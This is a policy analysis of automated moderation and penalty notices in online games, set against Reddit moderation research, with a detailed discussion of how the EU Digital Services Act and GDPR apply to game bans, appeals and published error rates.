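To learn what explanations do, a company would have to vary them for real penalties. Large experiments with real penalties are possible. *Suspense about Suspensions* describes two field experiments, covering nearly 800,000 users in total, on how long a temporary suspension should last. Northeastern University's *Longer suspensions on platforms like Roblox could help curb bad behavior* identifies the platform as Roblox. A trial of explanations could keep the suspension length constant and vary the notice.

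The company could assign each penalised account at random to one of three notices. The first would name the rule, the second would add the evidence, and the third would also highlight the offending words. Each account would get the same version for later penalties, because a player who had seen a fuller notice would see what a shorter one left out. The company wouldn't need a group that receives no explanation, which would be hard to justify to those players.

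To check whether the penalties were correct, moderators would review a random sample from each group without seeing the classifier's score or knowing which notice the player had received. The sample has to include penalties that nobody appealed. Otherwise the company would miss innocent players whom the notice had persuaded to accept the penalty.

A short survey could measure players' opinions using the same statements as Ma and colleagues. Many players won't answer, and those who do may be the angriest, so the company would have to check whether response rates differ between the groups. A notice that infuriates players might bring in more replies or fewer.

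The company would count how many players appeal and how many succeed, separately for correct and mistaken penalties. A fall in appeals would be an improvement only if it came from players who had broken the rules.

A test of whether explanations change players' later behaviour should start counting violations after the penalty ends, since a muted player can't abuse anyone in chat. It should measure violations per match or per message, because a player who plays less has fewer opportunities to offend. Players who leave the game must stay in the analysis, or a notice that drives away the worst offenders would seem to have reformed them. Some will return on new accounts, which the company can't always link to the old ones. Moderators should also read a sample of later chat that the classifier didn't flag, because players might respond to a notice that highlights words by misspelling them.

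The necessary number of players depends on the size of the difference the company wants to find. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of players in two groups who do something, such as offend again. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

players. Activision reported that 80% of penalised Call of Duty players didn't reoffend. If a better notice cut the share of repeat offenders from 20% to 18%, the trial would need about 6,000 players per group. That is a small number for a large publisher.

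Measuring the effect on innocent players takes more work, because they are few and moderators have to identify them. Suppose that 40% of wrongly penalised players appeal after one notice and 55% after another. The formula gives 170 wrongly penalised players per group. If 5% of penalties are mistakes, moderators would have to review about 3,400 penalties per group to find them, which would take about 570 hours for two groups at five minutes per penalty. Surveying these players instead would require about 34,000 reviews per group if only one in ten replied, so appeals are the more practical measure.

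## Reddit: how moderation on social media differs

Reddit, a discussion site, offers the closest thing to a field trial of explaining moderation decisions, because its moderators give reasons for some removals but not for others. Its posts are public, so researchers can follow what millions of people did after moderators removed one of their posts. In August 2026 the site had 130 million daily users and more than 100,000 communities, called subreddits, according to The Next Web (2026).

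### Volunteers, bots and local rules

Each subreddit covers one topic and has its own moderators, unpaid users who write its rules and enforce them alongside Reddit's site-wide policy. Many of these rules have nothing to do with abuse. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) describes one user who lost a post for asking a question outside the thread reserved for questions, and another whose post was removed because it didn't suit the subreddit's "aesthetic". Reddit users can choose which community's rules to post under, while a player matched with strangers gets the same rules as everyone else in the game.

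Reddit moderators work mainly through the modqueue, a list of posts and comments that users have reported or software has flagged. Lambert, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Ps and Qs*, report that moderators often spend more than five hours a week moderating, and that many spend more than 20.

AutoModerator, or Automod, is a bot that does much of the routine moderation on Reddit. Moderators write its rules, for example to remove any post that contains a certain phrase or comes from a new account. Automod is closer to a game's word filter than to a classifier like ToxBuster.

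Reddit has begun using a large language model, in a tool called Rules Hub, to judge whether a post violates the intent of a rule. *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026) reports that Reddit tested the tool in more than 700 communities and then opened it to newly created subreddits. Moderators choose whether the software sends a suspected violation to the modqueue, filters it or removes it. They can also try a rule on old posts before switching it on, and read logs of why the software acted. By comparing the trial results with their own past decisions, moderators could estimate how often the rule would flag acceptable posts or miss violations before it affects anyone. Reddit says the tool isn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities.

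Moderators can explain why they removed a post in a comment under it, a private message or a short tag, but they don't have to. In 2019 Reddit didn't automatically tell authors about a removal. The post stayed on the author's profile page, so an author could easily believe that others still saw it.

### How users judged their removals

Jhaver and colleagues surveyed Reddit users within hours of their posts being removed, while they could still recall the circumstances. Their software picked subreddits at random and collected 10,000 posts less than 12 hours old. Three hours later it checked which ones moderators had removed and invited the people who had posted them to take part. The researchers repeated this for seven days. Of the people they contacted, 8.2% responded, and 907 responses were usable.

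About 60% of these users disagreed that the removal was fair, and 24% agreed. When asked to describe their reaction, 37% wrote that they didn't understand why their post was removed, and 18% accepted the decision. About 42% had not noticed the removal until they received the survey invitation.

About 40% of the users said they had received an explanation, and they considered the removal fairer. The standardised coefficient was 0.384. To turn it into a difference between the two groups, one divides it by the standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer that 39.7% of people gave as yes:

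0.384 / √(0.397 × 0.603) ≈ 0.8

On average, users who received an explanation rated the removal about 0.8 standard deviations fairer than users who did not. Ma and colleagues found a difference of 0.77 for outcome fairness among penalised players. The two surveys asked different questions, so the close match may be partly luck. Both differences may also partly reflect better decisions by the moderators who give explanations.

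Users tended to rate removals as fairer when the explanation told them something new. Their ratings were about the same whether they thought a person or a bot had sent the explanation. This is a weak test, though, because only 72 users thought a person had written to them, while 182 thought it was a bot and 106 weren't sure. The researchers also used a single coefficient for these answers, as if they were points on a scale.

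Users who had read the subreddit's rules before posting considered the removal of their posts less fair, although the paper's abstract suggests the opposite. Some were sure they had complied, and others found the rules vague or ambiguous. Users who found the rules clear judged the removal more favourably. A game company that answers a complaint with a link to its code of conduct may therefore annoy players who have already read it.

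### What users did next

*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) examined users' behaviour rather than their opinions. In a sample of 32 million Reddit posts, users who received explanations for removals had lower odds of having later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators were not significantly more effective than those from bots. But moderators chose whom to write to, and they may have made more effort with users who seemed sincere.

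A newer study by Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu covers about 10,000 users and more than 99,000 posts in 40 subreddits. Alsup (2026), in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds*, reports that users whose posts were removed later broke fewer rules and received more upvotes. Some of that improvement would probably have happened anyway, because people tend to do better after their worst post. The study also found a larger improvement among users who received an explanation or guidelines. This comparison is less open to the same objection because both groups had posts removed.

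According to Alsup, users also seemed to learn from seeing that moderators had removed other people's posts. They may learn less from explanations addressed to someone else. In *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023) studied 85.5 million posts in the subreddits r/AskReddit and r/science. According to Lambert and colleagues' summary, explanations didn't reduce how often onlookers had their own posts removed. Onlookers may never have seen the removed post, so they may not know what the explanation refers to. In a game, a penalty notice normally reaches only the penalised player, so bystanders have even less to learn from.

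Lambert and colleagues also cite research on a feature that guides users towards the rules as they draft a post. The feature increased the number of posts that followed the rules and reduced moderators' work. A game could do something similar for typed chat, but not for speech, because players don't draft what they say aloud.

### Removals by bots and by people

Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, compared how users behaved after different kinds of moderators explained a removal. Their data cover 11.8 million explanations to 9.3 million users between 2021 and 2025. They used usernames to sort the moderators into bots, shared accounts that speak for the moderation team, and personal accounts. Bots wrote 86% of the explanations.

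The researchers scored each user's later behaviour in two ways. Self-censorship means posting much less than before, and resistance means continuing to break the rules. For self-censorship they calculated

x = ln[posts after / (posts before + 1)]

where the added 1 stands for the removed post, and then converted x to a probability:

P(self-censorship) = 1 / (1 + e^(1.443(x + 1.846)))

For resistance they used r, which is the number of further moderation actions divided by the sum of those actions and the user's later posts:

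P(resistance) = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(r − 0.5)))

Compliance is whatever remains when a user does neither:

P(compliance) = [1 − P(self-censorship)] × [1 − P(resistance)]

Suppose a user posted four times before the removal, including the removed post, and four times afterwards without further trouble. Then x is 0 and the compliance score is about 0.93. If the user posted only once afterwards, the score falls to about 0.66.

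Average compliance was 0.045 higher after an explanation from a bot than after one from a personal account, and 0.078 higher than after one from a shared team account. Users withdrew least after a bot's explanation and most after a team account's. Resistance was rare, and half the users in every group scored practically zero.

The bots handled very different cases from the human moderators. This table is calculated from the researchers' counts and leaves out explanations that gave another reason or no reason the researchers recognised.

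| Reason for removal | Bots | Team accounts | Personal accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account problems, such as too new or too low a score | 55% | 18% | 15% |
| Formatting or structure | 18% | 16% | 14% |
| Community rules or topic | 8% | 29% | 26% |
| Low-quality content | 5% | 17% | 16% |
| Spam or scams | 3% | 8% | 18% |
| Harmful or illegal content | 0.5% | 7% | 4% |

More than half of the bots' explanations concerned the user's account rather than what the user had written. A user whose account is too new only has to wait, and their next post will count as compliance. About 1% of all the explanations concerned harmful or illegal content, so the study has little to do with abuse, although some insults may fall under community rules.

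Zhou and colleagues found that the bots' advantage held within every category and was larger for harmful content than for formatting, so the difference in reasons can't fully explain it. But cases also differ within a category, because bots catch whatever matches a pattern and people handle the doubtful cases. Users who learn to misspell a forbidden word also count as compliant if nobody catches them again.

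The researchers suggest that people see a bot's message as the neutral application of a rule, but feel judged by a message from a person. A team account is neither clearly human nor clearly automated, so users may see no point in appealing and give up. The study recorded only behaviour, so it can't confirm these motives. Moderators could test the idea by randomly choosing whether to send the same message from a bot or a personal account.

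Longer, more elaborate explanations were associated with more resistance, and this link was nearly five times as strong for harmful content as for account problems. This may be because moderators write more to the users who cause the most trouble. Still, a game company shouldn't assume that a fuller notice will reform its worst offenders.

### Compliance with bots and distrust of AI judges

The players Sparrow and colleagues interviewed compared AI moderation to an unreliable police force and an uncaring judge. This doesn't contradict the Reddit result, because people can comply with moderation they don't trust. A user might add a missing tag to a title while resenting the bot that required it.

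A Reddit bot typically checks a fact that the user can also check, such as the age of an account. A classifier that flags "nice shot" in game chat instead estimates what the speaker meant, and the player can't verify that estimate.

Violations are also far more common on Reddit, where moderators remove about a fifth of all posts, according to earlier work that Jhaver and colleagues cite. If a fifth of posts broke a rule, a bot with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate would be right in 95% of its removals. In chat where 2.4% of messages are violations, a bot with the same error rates would be right in only 66%. Players would have better reason than Reddit users to distrust the same bot.

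Reddit and games also differ in who the human moderators are. Some Reddit users suspected moderators of political bias, and one wrote of being "punished for disagreeing with the mods' personal opinions". A bot at least has no personal grudge against users. In a game, the human reviewer is usually an employee or contractor who had no part in the dispute, so players can see human review as a protection against the software.

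The Reddit result therefore supports automatic enforcement of clear rules, with a short message naming the rule, but offers little support for letting software alone decide whether a joke was an insult. Rules Hub could be a better test because its model also has to interpret what people mean. If users comply as readily after its removals for incivility as after Automod's removals for formatting, the bots' advantage doesn't come only from easy cases.

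### Games and social media compared

| Social media | Online games | Errors in games | Data collection in games | Reasons in games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts persist | Speech vanishes | Harder to correct | Heavier | Harder to give without a recording |
| Mostly text, images and video | Talk mixed with play | More likely | Heavier | Harder to give for sabotage |
| Hours to review | A live match | More likely if software acts during the match | Little different | Harder to give during play |
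| Often only the content goes | Players can lose accounts and purchases | No more likely, but costlier | Longer storage of evidence | No harder to give, but more important |
| Outsiders can study posts | Match logs are private | Harder for outsiders to find | Less public exposure | Harder for outsiders to check |

Moderators on Reddit can read a post hours after it was written, along with the comments around it. To review speech in a game the same way, a company has to record players before it knows who will be abusive, as Riot does in Valorant. Typed game chat is largely the same as Reddit in this respect, because companies can store it as a log. Live speech on social media is as hard to review as speech in games. Ma and colleagues cite research in which moderators on Discord, a chat service popular with players, struggled to set explicit rules for voice communities.

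Ma and colleagues argue that players' behaviour is harder to judge than posts because it combines chat, character movement and the design of the game. Poor matchmaking can itself provoke abuse. Moderators need records of play as well as chat, and even those can be ambiguous. Decisions are also harder to explain. A moderator can quote an offensive post, but a notice about sabotage would have to describe a series of moves or include a replay.

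A victim of abuse in a match needs help within minutes, which often rules out human review. Reddit's moderators can take longer, and they can restore a post that a bot removed by mistake, though by then it may have lost most of its readers. In games, only measures that protect the current match are this urgent, and a two-week suspension can start later. The best argument for speed is evidence from Call of Duty that quick penalties reduced later reports more than delayed ones did. A company could mute a player immediately for the rest of the match and have a person decide on anything longer.

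**Cost of a mistake.** A Reddit user who loses a post can often write another a minute later. A player may lose chat, rewards, rank or access to certain kinds of match, and a permanent ban can take away everything the player has bought. This should affect the threshold. Let *s* be the probability that a flagged case is a real violation, B the benefit of acting on a real one, and C the harm of acting on a false one. Acting is worthwhile when

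*s* × B > (1 − *s*) × C, which means *s* > C / (B + C)

If a wrongful removal does as much harm as a rightful one does good, a company should remove a post when it is more than 50% sure that the post breaks the rules. If a wrongful ban does 99 times as much harm as a rightful one does good, the company should be 99% sure before banning. This stricter threshold leaves more abuse unpunished, so a game that relies on bans alone has to tolerate more false negatives than one that also blocks single messages. Social media companies also suspend accounts, and penalising video creators can reduce their income, so the threshold should depend on the penalty rather than the industry.

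Researchers could study Reddit largely from public posts, but they needed Activision's data to measure the effects of penalties in Call of Duty. Kou's studies of League of Legends relied on what punished players chose to write on forums, including Reddit. Outsiders can look for Reddit's false negatives because a post that moderators missed remains visible. Lambert and colleagues cite research showing that violations often go unmoderated. False positives are harder to judge from outside. Jhaver and colleagues didn't try to decide which removals were justified because they didn't know each community's norms.

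People who post publicly lose some privacy because they can't control who copies their posts. Zhou and colleagues obtained five years of Reddit data from an archive that anyone can download. Access to Reddit has also narrowed. Shan and Qiu collected their data before Reddit restricted the service they used, and Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* that Reddit is limiting what people can see without logging in.

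### Silence and inconsistency on social media

Despite the advantages of social media, its users face the same problems that players complain about. Ma and colleagues describe research on Facebook users who received no notice when the company removed their content and wondered which rule they had broken. Others asked why the company had penalised them and not someone else. YouTube creators also complained about inconsistent penalties.

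About 40% of the surveyed Reddit users had received an explanation, compared with 75% of the players whom Ma and colleagues surveyed. The real gap is probably smaller, because the players reported penalties they remembered, while the Reddit survey sampled recent removals whether or not the poster had noticed. Like League players, Reddit users came up with their own theories when they got no explanation. Many had seen posts like theirs stay up and couldn't work out why moderators had singled them out.

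Moderators may have the evidence for a removal and still not send it to the user. Shagun Jhaver, who led the survey, asked in Georgia Tech's *Cleaning Up the Community* whether it is fair to expect volunteers to do the extra work of explaining removals. A game publisher with paid staff and automatic notices has less excuse for not explaining its decisions. Jhaver and colleagues also warn that moderators who reveal exactly how their tools work help people evade them. That is a reason to keep Automod's word list secret, but moderators can still tell a user which rule a removed post broke.

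Large social media companies have recently begun to publish figures on their mistakes. For the first time, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* included data on the precision of its enforcement worldwide.

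## The EU Digital Services Act: a duty to give reasons and report errors

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires companies to publish figures on their moderation mistakes. The act, which has applied in full since February 2024, covers companies that carry or store what their users say. It regulates how they enforce their rules on insults and trash talk, but doesn't set those rules. This matters because 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced their own terms, not national or EU law, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

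### What the law requires

The Act gives some kinds of service more duties than others. An intermediary service carries or stores information for its users. A hosting service is an intermediary that stores information at a user's request, and an online platform is a hosting service that also spreads that information to the public. The table covers the articles most relevant to automated moderation, based on the text published by the Council of the European Union (2022).

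| Article | What the company must do | Which services | Small firms exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Explain its moderation rules and tools in clear terms, including its use of algorithms and human review | All intermediaries | No |
| 15 | Report on its moderation every year, with indicators of how accurate its automated tools are | All intermediaries | Yes |
| 17 | Give a penalised user a specific statement of reasons | Hosting services, including platforms | No |
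| 20 | Offer a free complaint procedure for at least six months | Online platforms | Yes |
| 21 | Cooperate with an independent dispute body that the user chooses | Online platforms | Yes |
| 24 | Send its statements of reasons to a public database and report the results of outside disputes | Online platforms | Yes |

A small firm here has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million.

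Article 17 affects a penalised player most directly. Suppose a company suspends the player who typed "uninstall, you worthless idiot". It must send the player a notice stating how long the suspension lasts and which facts it relied on. Where relevant, the notice must also say whether the company acted on a report or on its own scan, and whether software found the message or took the decision. It must name the rule, explain why the message breaks it, and tell the player how to contest the penalty. The notice must be precise enough for the player to do so effectively, which arguably means quoting the message. The company doesn't have to reveal the classifier's score, its threshold or the words that raised the score.

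Article 15 requires "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated tools but doesn't define either term. A company could report precision, recall, or the share of all its decisions that were right, and these can differ widely for the same classifier. The Commission's standard template includes accuracy indicators, the share of decisions that were fully or partly automated, and the outcomes of appeals, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*.

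Under Article 20, qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and software can't make those decisions alone. The Act has no such rule for the original penalty, so software may mute a player without anyone looking at the case, provided that a person is involved if the player complains. Players whose reports the company rejected can also complain, so the procedure can correct false negatives as well as false positives.

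A player who loses the complaint can take the dispute to an outside body under Article 21, free or for a nominal fee. The platform pays the body's fees if the player wins, and a player who loses normally doesn't have to cover the platform's costs. The body's decision doesn't bind the platform.

The public database lets outsiders count decisions by type and see how many involved automation. Since the entries must not contain personal data, outsiders will rarely be able to judge whether a particular decision was right.

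### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR also gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still take such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

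A one-day mute probably doesn't affect anyone significantly enough. A permanent ban that takes away years of purchases might, and a ban that ends a streamer's income very likely does.

It's also unclear how much a person has to do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. By the same reasoning, bans may still be "solely" automated if a moderator approves every one the classifier suggests.

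Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies depends on how a decision affects the person, whatever kind of service made it, and small firms aren't exempt. It could therefore protect a banned player in a game that the Digital Services Act's complaint rules don't cover.

### Which game services the Act covers

Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) writes in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that much of the games industry has assumed the Act doesn't apply to it because its business is entertainment. Her employer, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, convened a working group of academics, campaigners, industry members and a regulator. In the center's *Feedback for the European Commission on the draft Delegated Regulation* (2025), the group argued that the Act does apply. It said that gaming services are hosting services, and that a game is an online platform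 if sharing information publicly with other players is one of its principal features.

The Digital Services Act applies most clearly to games in which players publish their own creations. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated Roblox a very large online platform, a status for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Roblox had 46.6 million, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). By January 2027 Roblox must assess the risks its service creates, submit to yearly independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The working group places the worlds that players build in Fortnite in the same category as Roblox's games.

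Some large publishers already accept that the Act applies to them. Take-Two, the publisher of Grand Theft Auto, reports under Article 15 on services where players can create or upload content that others see. A Game Industry Library summary of the report lists ToxMod, voice-chat monitoring software of the kind used in Call of Duty, among the company's tools.

**Chat within a match** is the hardest case. The introduction to the Act lists internet telephony and other person-to-person communication among the "mere conduit" services, which only transmit information. The law firm Michalsons puts any game with multiplayer messaging in that group. The Act's definition of a platform excludes messages to a finite number of people chosen by the sender. A match has a finite number of players, but the matchmaking software chooses them, so chat between strangers only partly fits the exclusion. In a study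 for the Dutch regulator, the Information Law and Policy Lab (2025) found the same passage ambiguous for group chats on services such as Telegram and WhatsApp. A regional channel in a large role-playing game, which anyone on the server can read, looks much more like a public forum.

Keeping recordings doesn't obviously make match chat a hosting service, because hosting means storing information at the user's request, and Riot stores Valorant's voice chat for its own purposes. A game publisher could also argue that chat is a minor feature of a shooter, like the comments under a newspaper's articles, which the Act says may not count as a platform. That argument is weaker for games people play mainly to meet others.

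If match chat is only a conduit, Articles 14 and 15 apply to it but Articles 17, 20, 21 and 24 don't. A large publisher would then have to report the accuracy of its voice classifier, which Activision's voluntary progress reports omit, but the Act wouldn't oblige it to tell a muted player why. Because the Act applies to each feature of a service separately, a player penalised for a publicly visible offensive username might have stronger rights than one penalised for a slur in voice chat.

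**Sabotage and cheating.** The duty to give reasons covers penalties for information that the user provided. An insult is clearly information, but it is doubtful that deliberately walking into the enemy team counts as information too. The streamer Thebausffs might therefore not have been able to demand a fuller notice under the Act for his suspension in League of Legends.

Article 17 covers content that only breaks a company's terms as well as illegal content, and nearly all penalties for toxic behaviour are for the first kind. The industry's description of the law in Video Games Europe's *Account bans in online video games* is incomplete because it leaves out this kind. It gives the example of a suspension "to address illegal content", which the Act's transparency and complaint rules cover.

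*Who does the DSA apply to?*, from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, lists app stores as hosting services. Valve's *2025 Transparency Report* (2026), filed under a separate law on terrorist content, describes the company's game store, Steam, as a platform whose users share their own content with each other. In June 2026 the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, opened an investigation into Steam over the game Plantation Simulator. It is examining whether Steam has a proper system for reporting possibly illegal content and whether Steam responded appropriately to any complaints about the game (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). The investigation shows that regulators apply the Act to game stores, although it concerns a product on sale rather than a banned player.

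Discord (2026) says that some elements of its chat service "may qualify" as an online platform. It says these elements have well below 45 million monthly users in the EU, so Discord doesn't face the extra duties that Roblox now has.

A small firm, such as a studio with 20 employees, doesn't have to publish error rates or run the Act's complaint procedure. If it hosts players' creations, it still has to give reasons when it removes them or suspends the player who made them.

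### What games tell players about their rules

Article 14 requires a company to describe its moderation tools, but many games publish little about them. In *Analyzing Codes of Conduct for Online Safety in Video Games at Scale*, Jiang, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for the codes of conduct of 9,586 multiplayer games on Steam. Their software searched the web using a language model and kept only pages on the companies' official sites. They found codes for 350 games, just under 4%. Some companies use one code for several games, so there were 261 different documents.

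The true share may be higher. When two researchers checked the search on 100 random games, it was right for 91. If all nine errors were missed codes, and the same held across Steam, nearly 13% of the games would have one. The study also left out terms of service, where a company can meet Article 14 without writing a separate code, so a missing code is not a breach of the law.

Games with codes were far more popular, with about 74,000 Steam reviews on average against about 7,400 for all multiplayer games. Codes were most common among large online role-playing games, at 16.4%, while only 5% of shooters had one. Under the German age-rating system, 2.3% of games rated suitable for all ages had a code, compared with 7.7% of games rated for adults. Among smaller games, those with codes drew more complaints about toxicity in their reviews, probably because companies write codes after trouble starts.

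To analyse the text, the researchers trained a classifier on 592 passages they had labelled by hand. It reached an F1 score of 0.88 on passages from codes it hadn't seen. More than 80% of the codes covered harassment, hate and cheating, but only 24% mentioned matters related to children.

Some of the codes gave detailed instructions for filing a report, including which box to use for the link to an offender's avatar, and many offered a way to appeal. The codes were much vaguer about how companies detect abuse. Jiang and colleagues found that codes often give little information about enforcement thresholds, response procedures or whether the company penalises the same offence consistently. For most kinds of misconduct, the codes mentioned consequences more often than moderation methods. Of the passages about hate and discrimination, 11% mentioned a penalty and about 8% a method.

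A player reading such a code learns how to complain and what might happen to them, but not whether a person will look at the case. Article 14 specifically requires that information.

### Reversals on appeal

According to the European Commission, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in the Act's first two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. The games industry has one large set of comparable figures, in Roblox's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), which counts 3.13 million appeals by EU users in 2025 and gives the outcomes separately for removed content and for accounts.

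Outside bodies receive cases that a platform's own procedure didn't settle, and some that never went through it. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Threads and Pinterest, but not games, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

| Who reviewed the decision | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms themselves, two years | 165 million appeals | 30% |
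| Roblox, all appeals, 2025 | 3.13 million | 12% |
| Roblox, removed content | 374,000 | 25%, plus 7% in part |
| Roblox, suspended or closed accounts | 2.76 million | 11% |
| Outside bodies, on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, first half of 2025 | More than 1,800 disputes | 52% of closed cases |
| Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026 | 2,907 decisions with the content available | 59% |
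| Outside bodies, on Roblox, 2025 | 89 decisions | 29% |

Each of these percentages depends on who appeals, so none of them is an error rate. Suppose one company issues 10,000 penalties, 200 of them mistaken. Half of the wrongly penalised players appeal, but only 5% of the others do. The company receives 590 appeals and reverses 100, or 17%. A second company also issues 10,000 penalties but makes 1,000 mistakes, and half of all its penalised players appeal. It reverses 500 of 5,000 appeals, or 10%. The second company has the lower reversal rate even though it makes five times as many mistakes.

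Roblox may resemble the second company in one respect, because many of its users are children and guilty players have little reason not to appeal if it takes only a few clicks. Roblox also considers the severity of the violation and the player's behaviour on the platform when it decides an appeal, so it may reverse some decisions out of leniency rather than because they were wrong.

The number of appeals can't be compared with the number of penalties either. Roblox reports 2.56 million measures taken on its own initiative, fewer than the appeals it received, but that total leaves out penalties that followed ordinary abuse reports, and a player may appeal more than once. Roblox also doesn't break the appeals down by rule, and its rules cover scams, spam and copyright as well as speech. It files about 217,500 measures under illegal or harmful speech and 1.15 million under "other" violations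 of its terms. The reversal rate for insults could therefore be very different from 12%.

The median time for deciding an appeal was under an hour, which doesn't show whether a person considered each case. Roblox has thousands of moderators, and at three minutes per appeal, about 78 working full-time could review all 3.13 million.

Only 247 disputes about Roblox reached an independent outside body, about one for every 11,000 rejected appeals. Roblox implemented 51.9% of the outcomes, which would fit 14 of the 27 decisions that went fully or partly against it, so a player can win a dispute and still not get their account back.

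### When the evidence is missing

The Appeals Centre made 10,285 decisions in the year. In 72% of them, the platform hadn't sent the disputed content, so the centre decided for the user by default. These default decisions don't show whether the platform was right. If they counted as mistakes, platforms would have been wrong in 88% of cases. Without them, the figure is 59%.

Most of the defaults concerned suspended accounts. The centre received over 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but the platforms supplied enough information to review fewer than 150. It overturned 35% of those suspensions. The centre found against platforms more often when they had left reported content up (63%) than when they had removed it (52%). For reported hate speech that stayed online, the figure was 70%. People choose which cases to bring, so these figures can't show that platforms miss more abuse than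 they wrongly remove, but false negatives are a large part of what users dispute.

The problem of missing evidence would be worse in games. The NYU Stern Center notes that games mostly process private, short-lived material such as voice chat, which companies store briefly or not at all. If Article 20 applied, a Rocket League player could complain about a one-day voice mute five months later, long after Epic would normally have deleted the clip. Companies could solve this by keeping only the clips that led to penalties for the six months in which players can complain, which is much less intrusive than keeping everyone's speech.

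Olaizola Rosenblat raises the same difficulty for research. Roblox will have to open its data to approved researchers, but much of the conversation they would need to study harassment was not kept.

### Published error rates

Unity, the company behind a widely used game engine, reports 93.10% accuracy for decisions that its software makes alone. According to Unity's *Digital Services Act*, the software made 856,035 such decisions. At that accuracy, about 59,000 were wrong.

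But Unity's total also includes automated reviews that found nothing wrong, so a high share of its restrictions could be mistaken even with an overall accuracy of 93.10%. For example, if one in ten of the measures restricted something and half of the errors were wrongful restrictions, more than a third of the restrictions would have been mistaken. Unity also lists the true positive rate, another name for recall, among its main indicators.

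Meta's figures on its enforcement use precision, which comes closer to what a penalised user wants to know.

Roblox gives no error rate in its written report, which comes with a separate data file in the Commission's template. An error rate would matter because Roblox took 1.81 million of its 2.56 million own-initiative measures (71%) by automated means alone. Roblox has published error rates for its voice classifier, but they come from its engineers' test clips, not from penalties on real players.

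The report also describes voice moderation differently from the engineers. In the report, software transcribes speech and then classifies the text, while the engineers' model scores the sound directly. Roblox may have changed its system or simplified the description. The difference matters to players because transcription creates a written record that the company could store.

### Publicity as a route to redress

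Some players get a mistake corrected without any formal procedure. In September 2026 Call of Duty's anti-cheat system banned FormaL, a professional player, in a test version of a new game. His team, OpTic, posted that he had been banned "for playing too well", and the company quickly lifted the ban. Parreno (2026), in *Call of Duty RICOCHET Team Just Admitted They Placed An Erroneous Player*, asks whether a player who wasn't streaming would have been treated the same way. The company later traced the error to an overlap between two detection methods and fixed it, so the publicity may have helped other players too.

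Human review can introduce errors as well as remove them. That same month the studio Bulkhead permanently banned the streamer Summit1g from its shooter Wardogs after he had reported a cheater. According to yasimas's *新作FPSの「AIアンチチート」で有名配信者が誤BAN、CEOが謝罪* (2026), a human moderator, not the software, had confused him with the cheater, and the studio withdrew the ban at once. The head of the studio responded in a video, according to 24 Канал's *Замість читера забанили відомого стримера* (2026).

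Unknown players can also get a mistake corrected if it affects many of them at once. On 18 November 2026, an update to the shooter Apex Legends wrongly banned about 1,000 people as cheaters. *Apex Legends Reverses About 1,000 Incorrect Bans After Anti-Cheat Error* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that the developer, Respawn, disabled the faulty detection and reversed the bans. A sudden cluster of bans from one rule is easy to notice, so the complaint procedure matters most for an unknown player who is misclassified alone.

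### The case against disclosure

Companies have good reasons to keep some of their methods secret. Fenwick's *AI Moderation and Anti-Cheat Systems Could Become the Next Wave* (2026), a law firm's note to the games industry, points out that studios don't want offenders to reverse-engineer their detection or learn how thresholds work. Chat moderation is already vulnerable, since misspellings get many insults past classifiers such as ToxBuster. The risk is greater with cheating, because cheat sellers can test each new version against the detection system until one gets through.

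Notices can also expose the person who complained. Article 17 allows a company to name that person only where strictly necessary, but quoting the offending remark may be enough to identify them. In League of Legends, nine other players could have reported a remark made in a match's general chat, four could have reported one made in team chat, and only one could have reported a private message. Proactive scanning offers some protection, because players can then be penalised without anyone having complained.

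The cost of human review is heaviest for firms just above the size limit. A studio with 60 employees that received 100,000 complaints a year would spend 5,000 hours on them at three minutes each, the work of two or three full-time staff. The Act reduces the burden a little by requiring platforms, after a warning, to suspend the handling of complaints from people who frequently send obviously unfounded ones.

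The threat of lawsuits may also make companies reluctant to investigate their own mistakes. The law firm Fenwick expects more players and creators to challenge penalties in court now that a ban can lose them income, tournament places or expensive digital goods. Their lawyers may ask for internal discussions of false positives, training practices and enforcement statistics. A studio that has never measured its errors has less to hand over, so not measuring them can seem safer. Article 15 weakens this incentive by requiring larger companies to publish accuracy indicators. Fenwick advises studios to check that human review is meaningful, that they apply standards consistently, and that their terms describe automated systems accurately. The firm gains from warning about lawsuits, but this advice would also help players.

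Video Games Europe writes that when AI detects suspicious activity, human moderators make the final decision on a suspension, but adds that the process varies between games. Riot's automatic chat restrictions in Valorant don't fit that description, and the assurance is no substitute for figures on how often the moderators and the software are wrong.

The objections affect some disclosures much more than others.

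| Disclosure | Does it help evasion? | Could it expose a reporter? | Main cost |
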